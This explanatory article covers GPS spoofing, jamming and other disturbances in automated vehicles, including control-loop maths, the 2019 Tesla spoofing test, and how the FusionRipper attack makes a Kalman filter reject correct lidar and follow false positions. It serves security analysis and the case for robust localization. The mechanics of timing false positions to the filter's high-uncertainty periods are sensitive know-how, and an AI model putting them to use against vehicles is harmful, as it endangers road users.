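# GPS Spoofing, Wind and Other Disturbances in Automated Driving, and the Case for Robustness to Perturbed Inputs

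## How an automated vehicle turns sensor readings into steering

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, under stated conditions. Robotaxis and some freight trucks use these systems. No single sensor gives the vehicle's exact position, so the system estimates it from several imperfect sensors. It then compares the estimate with a planned path and steers to reduce the difference, repeating the whole process many times a second.

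A wrong sensor reading or an outside force on the vehicle can disrupt this process. Fog on a camera lens can cause a wrong reading, as can a false satellite signal, while a gust of wind moves the vehicle itself. Unlike fog or wind, GPS spoofing is deliberate. An attacker sends false satellite signals that make a receiver report a wrong position or time, and can choose the error that does the most harm. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps its performance within stated limits over a stated set of disturbances, so a truck that holds its lane in a strong crosswind may still have no protection against a false position.

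### What the sensors measure

GPS, the American system, is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). A receiver times radio signals from several satellites to compute its position, its speed and the time, usually between once and a few tens of times a second. An ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), a security study of self-driving cars, notes that a high-grade receiver reaches centimetre accuracy with corrections from ground stations.

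An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, typically a hundred times a second or more. A computer uses these measurements to calculate how the vehicle has moved since the last reading. The unit needs no outside signal, so it keeps working in a tunnel. But it measures only changes, and small errors accumulate as the computer adds them together. The robotaxi operator Waymo fits its vehicles with two inertial systems that cross-check each other, and either one takes over if the other develops a fault.

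Cameras record visible light, commonly at ten to several tens of images a second. The system relies on them for anything that involves colour or print, such as the traffic lights, signs and lane markings listed in the *Driverless Safety Report 2025* from Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks. Lidar sends out laser light and times the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, refreshed perhaps ten or twenty times a second. It works at night because it supplies its own light. Aurora's long-range lidar uses a continuous beam of varying frequency instead of pulses, so it also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, out to more than 450 metres. Radar does something similar with radio waves, at roughly the same rate as lidar. Its picture is usually coarser, but rain and fog affect it less.

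These rates are typical figures and vary by product. The sensors overlap by design. Waymo (2026) describes the lidar and radar in its sixth-generation sensor system as the backup for when a camera's view is limited.

### One control cycle

The cycle starts with localization, which means estimating where the vehicle is on its map. In high-level automated driving, this estimate must be accurate to within centimetres because a lane leaves little room on either side. Most systems use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate and weights each by its stated uncertainty. In Shen and colleagues' design, the system uses IMU readings to project the previous estimate forward one step, then corrects it with positions from the satellite receiver and the lidar. The usual algorithm for this is the Kalman filter. The lidar position comes from matching the latest scan against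 a stored three-dimensional map.

At the same time, perception finds the other cars, pedestrians and obstacles. Planning then chooses a path and a speed. Aurora's planner learns much of its behaviour from expert human drivers but must follow fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Control turns the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking. As the vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings and the process repeats.

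The cycle from sensor readings to steering repeats quickly. Waymo says its onboard chip allows decisions "within milliseconds", according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026). In the simulated driving tests in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), one step lasts a twentieth of a second. A truck at 65 miles an hour, Aurora's cruising speed, covers about a metre and a half in that time. The system's actions in one step also change what its sensors record in the next, so errors can compound. *AD²* makes this point about attacks on cameras, but it holds for any disturbance.

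Localization is especially important because perception, planning and control all use its output. Shen and colleagues add that in the high-level systems they examined, perception only detects obstacles, and the vehicle relies on localization alone to detect that it is leaving the road. In that design, even a flawless obstacle detector will not stop a car from driving off the road. The description dates from 2020 and may not fit every current vehicle. Aurora's cameras detect lane markings, which provides a second source of information about the lane. Whether a given system uses that information to overrule a bad position depends on its design.

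### Wind and false readings in the same loop

Control Engineering's *Noise and disturbances in process control* illustrates both problems with the example of a driver taking a large truck down a highway. When a crosswind pushes the truck sideways, the driver notices and steers back. If it is also snowing, the driver can't see the white lines properly and may correct for a position error that does not exist, which moves the truck out of position.

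Control theory has a compact way to write this down:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the vehicle's true state at step t, including its position, heading and speed. The command u(t) sets steering and speed, and the function f describes how the vehicle responds. The process disturbance w(t) is an outside force or change that alters the true motion, such as a gust or a patch of ice. The second line describes the readings the system receives. The function h gives the readings that perfect sensors would produce in state x(t), and the measurement disturbance v(t) is the error in the actual readings. A false GPS position is one source of this error. With a fogged lens, v(t) is the whole difference between the image the camera recorded and the one it would have recorded through clean glass.

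The controller receives only the sensor reading y, not the vehicle's true state x. If a disturbance w pushes the vehicle, x changes and y changes with it, so the controller can react to a real change. A change in the sensor error v also changes y, even though the vehicle is still where it should be.

A stripped-down case gives the sizes. Let x be just the sideways distance from the middle of the lane. Let P be the vehicle's sideways response to a unit of steering, and C the amount of steering the controller applies per unit of measured distance. Count w as the steering input that would have the same effect as the gust. Then

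x = P(u + w) and u = −C(x + v),

and putting the second into the first gives

x = [P / (1 + PC)] w − [PC / (1 + PC)] v.

The same two fractions appear in *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on feedback that uses d and n in place of w and v. Suppose PC is 20. A gust that would have carried an uncorrected vehicle one metre sideways moves it 1/21 of a metre, about 5 centimetres. A position reading that is wrong by one metre to the left moves the vehicle 20/21 of a metre, about 95 centimetres, to the right. Shen and colleagues put the sideways deviation that takes a car off the road at a little over 90 centimetres.

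A stronger controller slightly increases the effect of the false reading. With PC at 100, the gust moves the vehicle one centimetre off target and the false reading moves it 99 centimetres. The better the feedback holds the measured position on target, the more closely the real vehicle follows the error in the measurement. The system's own measurements also barely show the deviation. The measured distance from the lane centre is x + v, which is less than 5 centimetres for the one-metre error and a PC of 20.

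In a real vehicle, P and C depend on how fast their inputs change. When an error changes slowly, PC is large and the vehicle follows the error almost completely. When it changes faster than the heavy vehicle can respond, PC is small and the vehicle hardly moves. Random jitter in a position reading is therefore mostly harmless, but a steady offset or slow drift is not. Also, v in this calculation is the error in the estimate that reaches the controller. When that estimate combines several sensors, a one-metre error in the satellite position does not necessarily produce a one-metre error in the estimate.

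The equations do not distinguish between sources of the error v. Satellite signals bouncing off buildings and a spoofer's transmitter both contribute to v, and the controller responds identically to identical errors. The two sources differ in which errors they produce, because an adversarial attack is an input that someone chose to make the system fail. An attacker could choose a slow drift, for example.

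### How much depends on satellites

The damage a false satellite position can do depends heavily on how the vehicle uses satellite positioning, which varies between companies.

Waymo maps an area in detail before driving there and matches the map with live sensor data to find the car's place on the road, "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS". The word "solely" suggests that Waymo still uses GPS to some extent. According to an older post on Robohub, a robotics site, early map-based cars used GPS to narrow the search, so the computer did not have to compare its scan with the whole map.

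Aurora's trucks follow the same broad approach. The company's 2025 safety report describes a localization system that fuses several sensors and stays accurate through sensor failures, heavy traffic and bad weather. Aurora's *The Atlas* (2019) describes a map divided into pieces about the size of a city block, each with its own coordinates. The truck finds its position relative to nearby mapped objects, which Aurora says is much more accurate than using GPS. On this account, a truck that steers by nearby walls and lane lines has little need for its exact global coordinates, so a satellite error of a metre or two should matter less than it would to a vehicle that steered by them.

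That is probably right, but these are developers' descriptions of their own products, and neither includes the key detail, which is how much weight the fusion gives to satellite positions. The Baidu system that Shen and colleagues studied also matches lidar scans to a detailed map, yet it still feeds satellite positions directly into the estimate, so a good map does not by itself make a vehicle independent of GPS.

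Driver assistance is a different case, since a person stays responsible and can take over. General Motors' Super Cruise steers hands-free on mapped roads while the driver watches. According to General Motors' *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), the car locates itself down to the lane by comparing its sensor readings with a map that survey vehicles made with lidar. The company's GMC brand also lists GPS data among the inputs, and its Chevrolet brand tells owners that GPS must be available. General Motors' *Super Cruise Unavailable With “No Road Information” Message* (2026), a bulletin for technicians, explains that Super Cruise does not switch on if the car's telematics module fails to track satellites. The wording of the message suggests that the car uses satellites to establish which road it is on, and therefore whether the feature may operate there. The driver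 can then drive by hand, a fallback that a robotaxi with an empty front seat lacks.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S manual, describes another system that requires an attentive driver. The system "primarily uses visual data", and up-to-date maps improve its accuracy. Cameras on all sides of the car feed neural networks that model the surroundings and make the driving decisions. The car presumably needs a rough position to follow a route, but an error in that position seems more likely to cause a wrong turn than a drift out of the lane. This system is more vulnerable to problems with its cameras, and the manual gives an obscured camera as an example of why it might become unavailable.

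"Camera-first" and "end-to-end" describe separate properties. An end-to-end system, as Sahu and colleagues define it, maps raw sensor inputs directly to control signals or a trajectory, while a modular system passes results between separately built stages. Their formal model of an end-to-end system takes in satellite positions and IMU readings along with cameras, lidar and radar. An end-to-end system may well depend on GPS, then, but it is harder to find out how much than in a modular system. A modular vehicle has a position estimate that an engineer can read and compare with the true position. In an end-to-end network, any corresponding information is spread over internal features that nobody designed to be read.

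### Where the system may drive, and how it stops

Developers don't claim that their vehicles can cope with every disturbance, and each states an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to operate. Aurora's ODD covers geography, speed, time of day and weather, and sets a limit on wind. ODDs are now part of international regulation too. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft of the rules, manufacturers must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

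When conditions leave the ODD or something breaks, the vehicle has to reach a safe end state, called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. UN documents use the term "mitigated risk condition", according to *ADS* (2026), from the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. Under a UN guidance proposal that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and may do so in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway, or in the nearest parking spot.

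Those places are not equally safe, and the usual definition doesn't specify which one the system must reach. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found two meanings in J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The "attainable" condition is the best the vehicle can reach given everything that limits it, including faults in the ADS. The "expected" condition is what the vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of any faults in the ADS.

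When position data is bad, the expected condition can differ from the attainable one. Suppose a truck's localization has failed, but its brakes and steering work and the shoulder beside it is empty. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. But pulling over requires a reliable estimate of where the shoulder is, so the truck may only be able to stop in a live lane. Reaching either condition also requires the system to detect a problem. With a false position, the measured distance from the lane centre can stay within a few centimetres of zero, so a monitor that checks only that distance would not trigger a stop.

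## How satellite positioning is lost or falsified

A false GPS position starts with wrong distances to the satellites. Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, according to *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from NIST, the US national measurement institute. A signal from directly overhead therefore takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

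Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so small timing errors become large distance errors. The satellites carry atomic clocks that keep time to within three billionths of a second, which corresponds to about 90 centimetres. An ordinary receiver has a much cheaper clock. If that clock is wrong by a millionth of a second, every distance comes out wrong by 300 metres. The receiver gets around this by treating its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i, it has the equation

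r(i) = |p − s(i)| + c·b + e(i)

Here r(i) is the measured distance, p the receiver's position, s(i) the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. e(i) covers everything else that lengthens or shortens the measurement. A position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

An error that adds the same amount to every distance does not change the computed position, because the receiver absorbs it into the clock term b. If only one distance is wrong, the position shifts, but with five or more satellites the receiver can often detect the error because no position fits all the equations. If all the distances are wrong in a way that fits some other place, the equations remain consistent and the receiver reports that place.

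### Why the signals are weak and easy to copy

*GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, a set of slides from the United Nations space office (UNOOSA), describes a satellite 23,000 kilometres away that transmits at about 30 watts. The signal weakens by a factor of about 10^18 on the way down, so about 30 billionths of a billionth of a watt arrives, which is below the natural background noise. A receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known pattern. The receiver slides its own copy of the pattern along the incoming noisy signal until the two match.

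The signal from a mobile phone one kilometre away is over a million times stronger than the GPS signal, according to another version of the UNOOSA slides. Phones don't normally drown out GPS, because international radio rules assign them other frequencies. A transmitter that does use the satellite frequencies, by accident or on purpose, has an advantage because it is so much closer than the satellites. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the same transmitter's signal is about 500 million times stronger at one kilometre than at 23,000 kilometres.

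Civilian signals are also easy to imitate. Their operators publish the patterns and message formats so that any company can build a receiver, and anyone can use them to learn what a genuine signal looks like. For most of the history of satellite navigation, the open signals carried no form of signature, so a receiver could not check who had sent them. Europe's Galileo system has begun to authenticate its civilian messages. *ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a study that the Greek engineering company KENOTOM led for the European Space Agency (ESA), places vehicle checks that use this feature at only level five or six on a nine-level scale of technical readiness.

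### Blocked, reflected and delayed signals

The most ordinary failures occur without any interfering transmitter, when tall buildings block part of the sky. In a narrow street, the satellites still in view lie mostly along the line of the street, so the receiver can determine its position along the street better than across it. A car needs its position across the street to stay in its lane.

Buildings also reflect signals, and a reflected signal travels farther than a direct one. Multipath occurs when the direct signal and its reflections arrive together. If a building blocks the direct signal and only a reflection gets through, the measured distance is always too long by the extra distance the reflection travels, so averaging many readings does not remove the error. KENOTOM gives multipath errors of several metres for ordinary measurements and decimetres for more precise measurements that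 track the phase of the radio wave.

In a city, the receiver usually reports a noisy position and sometimes a plainly wrong one. KENOTOM warns that the output can switch between valid, degraded and misleading within seconds. The company also cites trials in which lidar helped to identify the satellites hidden behind buildings. With that help, the precise receivers reached their centimetre-level mode about 30% of the time, up from about 14%, but a car that depended on that mode would still lack it more than two-thirds of the time.

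In a tunnel, the receiver has no signal and reports no position. After the exit, it must find the satellites again, and its first positions may be unstable.

The upper atmosphere causes errors over much larger areas. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) explains that charged particles in the ionosphere, which the Sun influences, can delay or disrupt signals. A delay of ten billionths of a second adds three metres to the measured distance. The delay depends on the signal's frequency, so a receiver that uses two frequencies can calculate and subtract most of it. Most driver-assistance and automated-driving systems now support such receivers, according to *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026). A strong disturbance can still make a receiver lose satellites. Rain has little direct effect on satellite signals, though KENOTOM notes that wet roads reflect them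 slightly more.

### Interference and jamming

Some faulty or poorly designed equipment emits radio signals on the satellite frequencies. *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), US government guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, calls this "interference" and uses "jamming" only when it is deliberate. Both raise the noise level in the receiver. As the noise grows, the receiver's position estimate becomes less steady and is then lost.

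Whether interference is deliberate mainly affects how long it lasts and where it occurs. A faulty device tends to stay in one place until someone finds it, while a jammer can be carried in a moving car. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, notes that sellers offer jammers online as "personal privacy protection devices". A driver might use one to hide from an employer's tracker and also block satellite signals to nearby cars. KENOTOM warns that cheap consumer jammers can disable driver-assistance functions that depend on satellites, such as intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit.

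Losing satellites is a serious problem for a vehicle that relies on them, but the vehicle can detect the loss. The receiver reports fewer satellites, a larger uncertainty or no position, and the rest of the system can then switch to other sensors or stop the vehicle.

### A confident false position

Spoofing gives no such warning. The receiver locks on to imitation signals and solves its equations correctly, but with false inputs. The false signals can change the measured distances r(i) in the equation above or carry false data about the satellites' positions s(i). If the inputs agree with one another, the receiver cannot detect the error from the equations alone.

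Spoofing is the most dangerous of these failures because it can make a receiver report a false position with low uncertainty. A receiver normally estimates its uncertainty from the strength of the signals, the spread of the satellites across the sky and how well the satellite measurements agree. Jamming and tall buildings make these indicators worse. Convincing false signals can leave the indicators normal, or even better than normal, since the false signals may be stronger and cleaner than the real ones. Sensor fusion then gives the false position more weight than it would give a poor position with a large stated uncertainty.

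The false position can also be plausible yet wrong enough to cause harm. KENOTOM reports that low-cost spoofers can shift a vehicle's position by tens of metres. A far smaller error is enough to take an automated car out of its lane.

Spoofing can happen without an attacker. The US guidance gives the example of a GPS repeater, which picks up satellite signals outdoors and rebroadcasts them inside a building. The rebroadcast adds the same delay to every signal, so a device that receives it treats the delay as clock error and reports the position of the repeater's outdoor antenna instead of its own. That false position stays fixed, whereas an attacker can keep changing the error as a particular truck moves.

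### Regional interference and bystanders

Much of the interference now in the news comes from armed forces that jam or spoof satellite signals to stop drones and missiles, not cars. Everyone else in range loses the signals too. According to ESA, malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. In November 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies were retraining their crews in traditional navigation.

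Aviation has similar problems. New Space Economy, a blog about the space industry, reports nearly 123,000 disrupted flights in Europe in four months of 2025. ORNL cites independent trackers that record thousands of aircraft jamming cases and hundreds of spoofing incidents a day. The consequences can be severe even far from a war. One report attributed a plane crash in New Mexico to jamming by the US military (Combs, 2026, *US military GPS jamming caused plane crash in New Mexico, report says*).

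The source of the interference may not be on the ground. ESA reports that monitoring stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim helped researchers trace powerful interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system. The satellite company Xona has also measured interference from orbit. According to the Space.com article *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*, GPS signals at the altitude of Xona's satellite fell from the usual 40 decibels to as little as 10 over the worst areas, a thousandfold drop. Xona sells an alternative to GPS and benefits from alarm about GPS, but its finding fits the reports from ships and aircraft.

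These figures don't measure how often road vehicles lose satellite positioning. An aircraft at cruising height has a clear line to interfering transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while hills and buildings shield a car from many of them. No comparable count exists for roads. According to ESA, current interference data come from pilots' reports and exist only where aircraft fly. An Austrian company, Dimetor, is trying to extend coverage with satellite receivers on mobile phone towers. Säger and colleagues propose collecting signal-quality data from fleets of vehicles, and note that nobody has yet set up such a shared service for roads.

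Regional spoofing also affects road users. In 2024, false signals meant to confuse drones and missiles caused navigation apps in Israel to place drivers at Beirut's airport. This is a nuisance for a person using a map app. An automated vehicle could in principle reject such a position easily, since a car cannot move that far between two readings.

When false signals reach a car that isn't their target, the resulting position will often be obviously wrong, because the sender isn't trying to deceive that car. An attacker who targets one vehicle can keep the false position close to the true one. A vehicle that passes safely through a region of heavy interference has therefore shown that it can drive without satellites or reject absurd positions, but it may still accept a position that is only slightly wrong.

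### False truck positions in cargo theft

Freight companies track valuable loads by GPS, so a thief who can make a stolen truck appear to be on its route gains time to empty it. The claim that this now happens regularly comes from the 2026 Transportation Industry Cybersecurity Trends Report by the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a US trade body. RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* quotes the association as calling GPS spoofing "a prevalent technique" in the organised thefts of 2025.

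The association uses "spoofing" for criminals who "manipulate location data of trucks or trailers". A thief might do this by sending false satellite signals to the tracker, or by falsifying the data afterwards, for example by breaking into the account that displays the truck's position. Only sending false signals is spoofing in the technical sense. Falsifying the data afterwards deceives a dispatcher but doesn't affect any receiver, so it could not steer an automated truck off the road.

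The best-known case, the theft of two truckloads of tequila worth more than $1 million, is hard to classify. Work Truck's *Digital Cargo Theft Hits New Level with Santo Tequila Heist* (2025) presented it as a data crime, with no hijacking on the road. ORNL says thieves "spoofed GPS" in what appears to be the same theft, but notes that the case was not part of its own research. Neither description establishes that anyone transmitted a false satellite signal.

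The thefts have since moved to more expensive goods. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves hack accounts, spoof GPS signals and send stolen computer hardware to China. Fortune (2026), citing the theft-tracking firm Verisk CargoNet, reports that cargo theft incidents fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but the average loss per theft grew from about $200,000 to almost $275,000. RF Design cites the same firm for a 60% increase in cargo theft, which can't be the number of incidents and is probably the value of the losses. The totals cover all cargo theft, so they don't measure how common false positions are.

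The thefts are relevant to automated trucks mainly as evidence of motive, since organised groups already profit from falsifying a truck's location. Today a human driver knows the true position whatever the tracker reports, but a driverless truck has no such person on board. RF Design raises the possibility that criminals will use spoofing and jamming directly against autonomous trucks.

### The 2019 test on a Tesla

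In 2019, Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company that sells protection against GPS spoofing, ran the most widely cited test on a production car. It sent false GPS signals to a Tesla Model 3 using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that could change lanes and take motorway exits along a planned route. The team fixed the antenna for the false signals to the car's roof, which it said was to avoid affecting other road users. By Regulus's account, the car was still about three miles from its planned exit when the false signals began, but it slowed sharply, signalled right and turned off the main road as if the exit were just ahead.

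Tesla replied that spoofing can affect any product that uses public GPS signals and that the test had revealed no weakness specific to its cars. It dismissed the claims as another company's marketing and said that drivers using Autopilot remain responsible and can take over at any time. It also said it was working on safeguards.

Mounting the antenna on the roof gave the false signals the best possible conditions, so the test provides little evidence about whether an attacker could do the same from another car. Regulus also had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. But the test did show how the car behaved once it accepted a false position, and Tesla did not dispute that behaviour in its reply. The false position made the car take a wrong turn but not drift out of its lane, which fits a car that steers mainly by its cameras.

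Tesla has replaced much of its driving software since then, so the result cannot be assumed to apply to its current cars. A better place for a new test would be Jammertest, an annual event in northern Norway where participants expose their equipment to real jamming and spoofing outdoors. ESA tests new technology there, and carmakers can test complete vehicles. But carmakers have little reason to publish bad results, and there is still little public evidence on named production models.

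### What automated driving needs from satellites

The two ESA studies come from NAVISP, the agency's programme for navigation technology. Both examine what positioning driver assistance and automated driving need and where current technology falls short. KENOTOM presented its results in September 2026. Its clearest finding is that satellites alone do not deliver an error of 10 centimetres or less 95% of the time, especially with the low-cost receivers in mass-market cars. The company concludes that satellite positioning is necessary but must be combined with other sensors and with checks on its reliability.

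KENOTOM also rates how far each driving function depends on positioning, and it rates robotaxis as very highly dependent. These ratings cover positioning in general, which in the study includes detailed maps and inertial sensors as well as satellites. A robotaxi that matches lidar scans to a map could therefore earn a high rating while using satellites very little. The study also warns that spoofing can misalign lane-keeping assistance, although its own overview lists that function among those that work from cameras and similar sensors. The warning applies only to cars whose lane keeping uses a satellite position.

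In results presented in July 2026, Säger, Mänz and Halft of the German firm acitoflux scored 24 uses of automated driving and driver assistance on ten aspects of positioning. A score below 0.5 means no significant gap, and one above 2.5 means the gap blocks the use altogether. Technical performance averaged 1.57, while cost and other obstacles to wide deployment averaged 1.86. Both averages fall in the study's "strong constraints" band, and the difference between them is small for scores that rest on the analysts' judgement. Both studies were also meant to recommend projects for ESA to fund, which gave the analysts a reason to look for gaps.

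Säger and colleagues find that the main gaps lie in availability, robustness and verification, and "not accuracy alone". They define robustness as performance under disturbed or hostile conditions, including jamming and spoofing. KENOTOM likewise asks for positioning that detects and flags misleading data in time. A receiver accurate to two centimetres under an open sky may be no better than a cheap one at detecting a false signal. According to Säger and colleagues, the industry is therefore moving towards systems that report each position with a measure of how far the vehicle can trust it.

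## What a false position does inside sensor fusion

How far a false satellite position moves the vehicle depends on the sensor fusion, which usually uses a Kalman filter. Shen and colleagues surveyed 18 papers on fused localization from the main robotics conferences of 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used one. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, still lists a variant, the error-state Kalman filter, as a common choice.

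### How the filter weighs a reading

A Kalman filter stores an estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For the sideways position alone, call the estimate x̂ and its variance P. The variance is the square of the uncertainty, so an uncertainty of 10 centimetres gives a P of 0.01 square metres. (This P is unrelated to the steering response P in the earlier calculation.)

The filter first predicts where the vehicle is now:

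x̂ ← x̂ + m

P ← P + Q

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. m is the sideways movement since the last step, computed from the IMU, and Q is the uncertainty that this imperfect measurement adds. With predictions alone, P would keep growing.

When a position reading z arrives from the satellite receiver or the lidar, the filter corrects its prediction. Each reading comes with its own stated variance R:

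K = P / (P + R)

x̂ ← x̂ + K(z − x̂)

P ← (1 − K)P

The gain K, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the reading that the filter closes. K is close to 0 when the filter's uncertainty is small compared with the reading's, so the estimate hardly moves, and close to 1 when the filter's uncertainty is comparatively large, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading.

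Each correction reduces P, and the reduction is the same whether the reading is right or wrong, because z does not appear in the last line. The filter's estimated uncertainty therefore shrinks even when it accepts a false position.

Most filters also check a reading before they use it. The usual check is the chi-squared test, which a reading passes if

(z − x̂)² / (P + R) ≤ 3.841

Since 3.841 is 1.96 squared, a reading fails when it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the estimate. The standard deviation is √(P + R), which combines the uncertainties of the estimate and the reading. If both stated uncertainties are correct and the errors follow a bell curve, about one genuine reading in twenty fails. Some filters discard a failed reading, and others apply part of the correction.

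### Why fusion should defeat a false position

Suppose the satellite receiver reports an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, and an attacker wants to move the estimate as far as possible with one false reading. How far the attacker can move it depends on how uncertain the filter already is. The numbers below are illustrative and follow from the formulas.

| Filter's own uncertainty | Gain K | Largest false offset that passes the test | Shift in the estimate |
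|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.04 | 0.20 m | 0.8 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.80 | 0.44 m | 35 cm |

With an uncertainty of 2 centimetres, fusion works as intended. The test rejects any offset above 20 centimetres, and an offset just below that limit moves the estimate by less than a centimetre. The lidar then supplies a correct position, which removes part of that shift before the next satellite reading arrives. Many engineers therefore expected fusion to defeat GPS spoofing in practice.

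With an uncertainty of 20 centimetres, the limit roughly doubles, but the shift becomes 45 times larger. Most of the increase comes from the gain. Because the filter's own estimate is very uncertain, the filter moves it 80% of the way to the position the receiver reports.

Engineers can't fix this simply by making the test stricter. When a car leaves a long tunnel, its position estimate might have an uncertainty of a metre and might well be off by that much. The filter has to accept a satellite reading a metre from the estimate, and give it almost full weight, or it would never recover. A stricter test would also reject more genuine readings, including correct ones from the lidar.

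### How the filter comes to reject the lidar

In the example with 20 centimetres of uncertainty, accepting the false reading leaves the filter's estimate 35 centimetres off but lowers its stated uncertainty to about 9 centimetres. Now a correct lidar position arrives with a stated uncertainty of 10 centimetres. The test allows a difference of 26 centimetres between that reading and the estimate, but the actual difference is 35, so the filter rejects the correct reading as an outlier.

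The filter would accept a less certain lidar reading, but the reading would not help much. If its stated uncertainty were 20 centimetres, the gain would be one sixth and the estimate would move back by only 6 centimetres. Five such readings would remove about half of the error, if we ignore the uncertainty that the predictions add in between.

Meanwhile, the next false satellite reading passes the filter's check more easily, because the filter compares it with the current estimate, which has already moved towards the false position. The check that protected the vehicle now excludes the lidar's readings instead of the attacker's.

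Shen and colleagues did the founding study of this failure. They found it in the localization software of Apollo, the automated-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, which was already running a robotaxi service. Baidu's engineers had reported that the software was accurate to 0.054 metres on real roads, the best figure in the conference papers that Shen and colleagues surveyed. The software gets one position a second from the GPS receiver and five from the lidar.

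Baidu released the fusion software only in compiled form, so the researchers could not read its equations. They fed it altered driving data and recorded the output. For each ten-second window, they searched for the false GPS positions that would push the estimate farthest sideways. Because the search optimised one reading at a time, its result only approximates the upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in ten seconds.

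The first data set was synthetic and described a car on a straight road at a constant 45 miles an hour, with no sensor noise and no error in the genuine positions. The largest deviation in any window was 0.076 metres, far too small to take a car out of its lane.

A four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, gave a very different result. The deviation still stayed below half a metre in 71% of windows, but it exceeded two metres in 14%, and in all of those it grew exponentially. The test values in the software's logs showed that the lidar positions had become outliers in the later part of these windows, so they no longer corrected the estimate, which let the deviation grow. When the researchers removed the lidar from the noise-free data, the deviation grew in the same way.

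Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The vehicle still has a working lidar and an accurate map, but its position estimate now follows the satellite receiver alone. The attacker can then use more false readings to push the estimate as far as they want.

The 14% figure deserves some caution. A four-minute drive contains only about 25 separate ten-second windows, so the windows in the study must overlap, and a few bad stretches of road could account for most of the failures. The result proves that the effect occurs in real sensor data, but we can't tell from it how much of an ordinary drive is vulnerable.

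### Ordinary noise creates the opportunity

The real recording differed from the synthetic data mainly in its noise. Real lidar positions are slightly wrong, and their stated uncertainty varies along the road. Shen and colleagues therefore looked for the conditions that came before a take-over. They derived four candidates from the filter's equations: the filter's uncertainty at the start, the lidar's stated uncertainty, the distance between the lidar position and the estimate, and the motion that the IMU measured.

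The filter's initial uncertainty and the lidar's uncertainty mattered most. In a test of association, their odds ratios were about 21 and 12 respectively, where 1 would mean no association and the researchers counted anything above 9 as strong. The distance between lidar and estimate had a weaker association, at about 6, and IMU motion had an odds ratio of about 2, which was not statistically significant. These statistics are less certain than they look because the windows overlap, but the result agrees with the formula for the gain, in which the satellite receiver contributes more of the correction when P is large or the lidar is uncertain.

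In the doctoral thesis *Spoofing Attack Technology of Autonomous Vehicle Multi-Sensor Navigation System*, Chang (2025) analysed the errors separately and found that the same two uncertainties matter, along with the uncertainty of the satellite positions and how often each sensor reports. Chang also links these factors to the surroundings, since tall buildings hide satellites and rain, snow and fog make lidar positions less certain. In weather that Chang's model rated as easy for an attacker, more than 57% of simulated attacks on real driving data succeeded.

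So a natural disturbance and a deliberate attack can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Fog by itself does not move a car out of its lane, and a filter with low uncertainty can withstand a false position. A developer who tests the vehicle in fog with genuine satellite signals, and against spoofing on a clear day, could miss the problem in both tests.

Good average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out either. Baidu's system was accurate to about 5 centimetres but still had periods when its uncertainty was high enough for a take-over. An attacker outside the car can't observe the filter's uncertainty and would find it very hard to control, so the attacker has to wait for one of these periods. FusionRipper, the demonstration attack by Shen and colleagues, exploits them when they occur.

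### From a wrong estimate to a car off the road

How far the estimate must move depends on the width of the car, the lane and the shoulder. Shen and colleagues based their figures on the Lincoln MKZ, Apollo's reference car, and US design guidelines for road widths. On a local road, a car that starts in the middle of its lane leaves the paved surface after a sideways deviation of 0.895 metres. On a highway, where lanes and shoulders are wider, it takes 1.945 metres. The car has to move 2.405 metres on a local road or 2.855 metres on a highway to end up entirely in the neighbouring lane, where it may face oncoming traffic.

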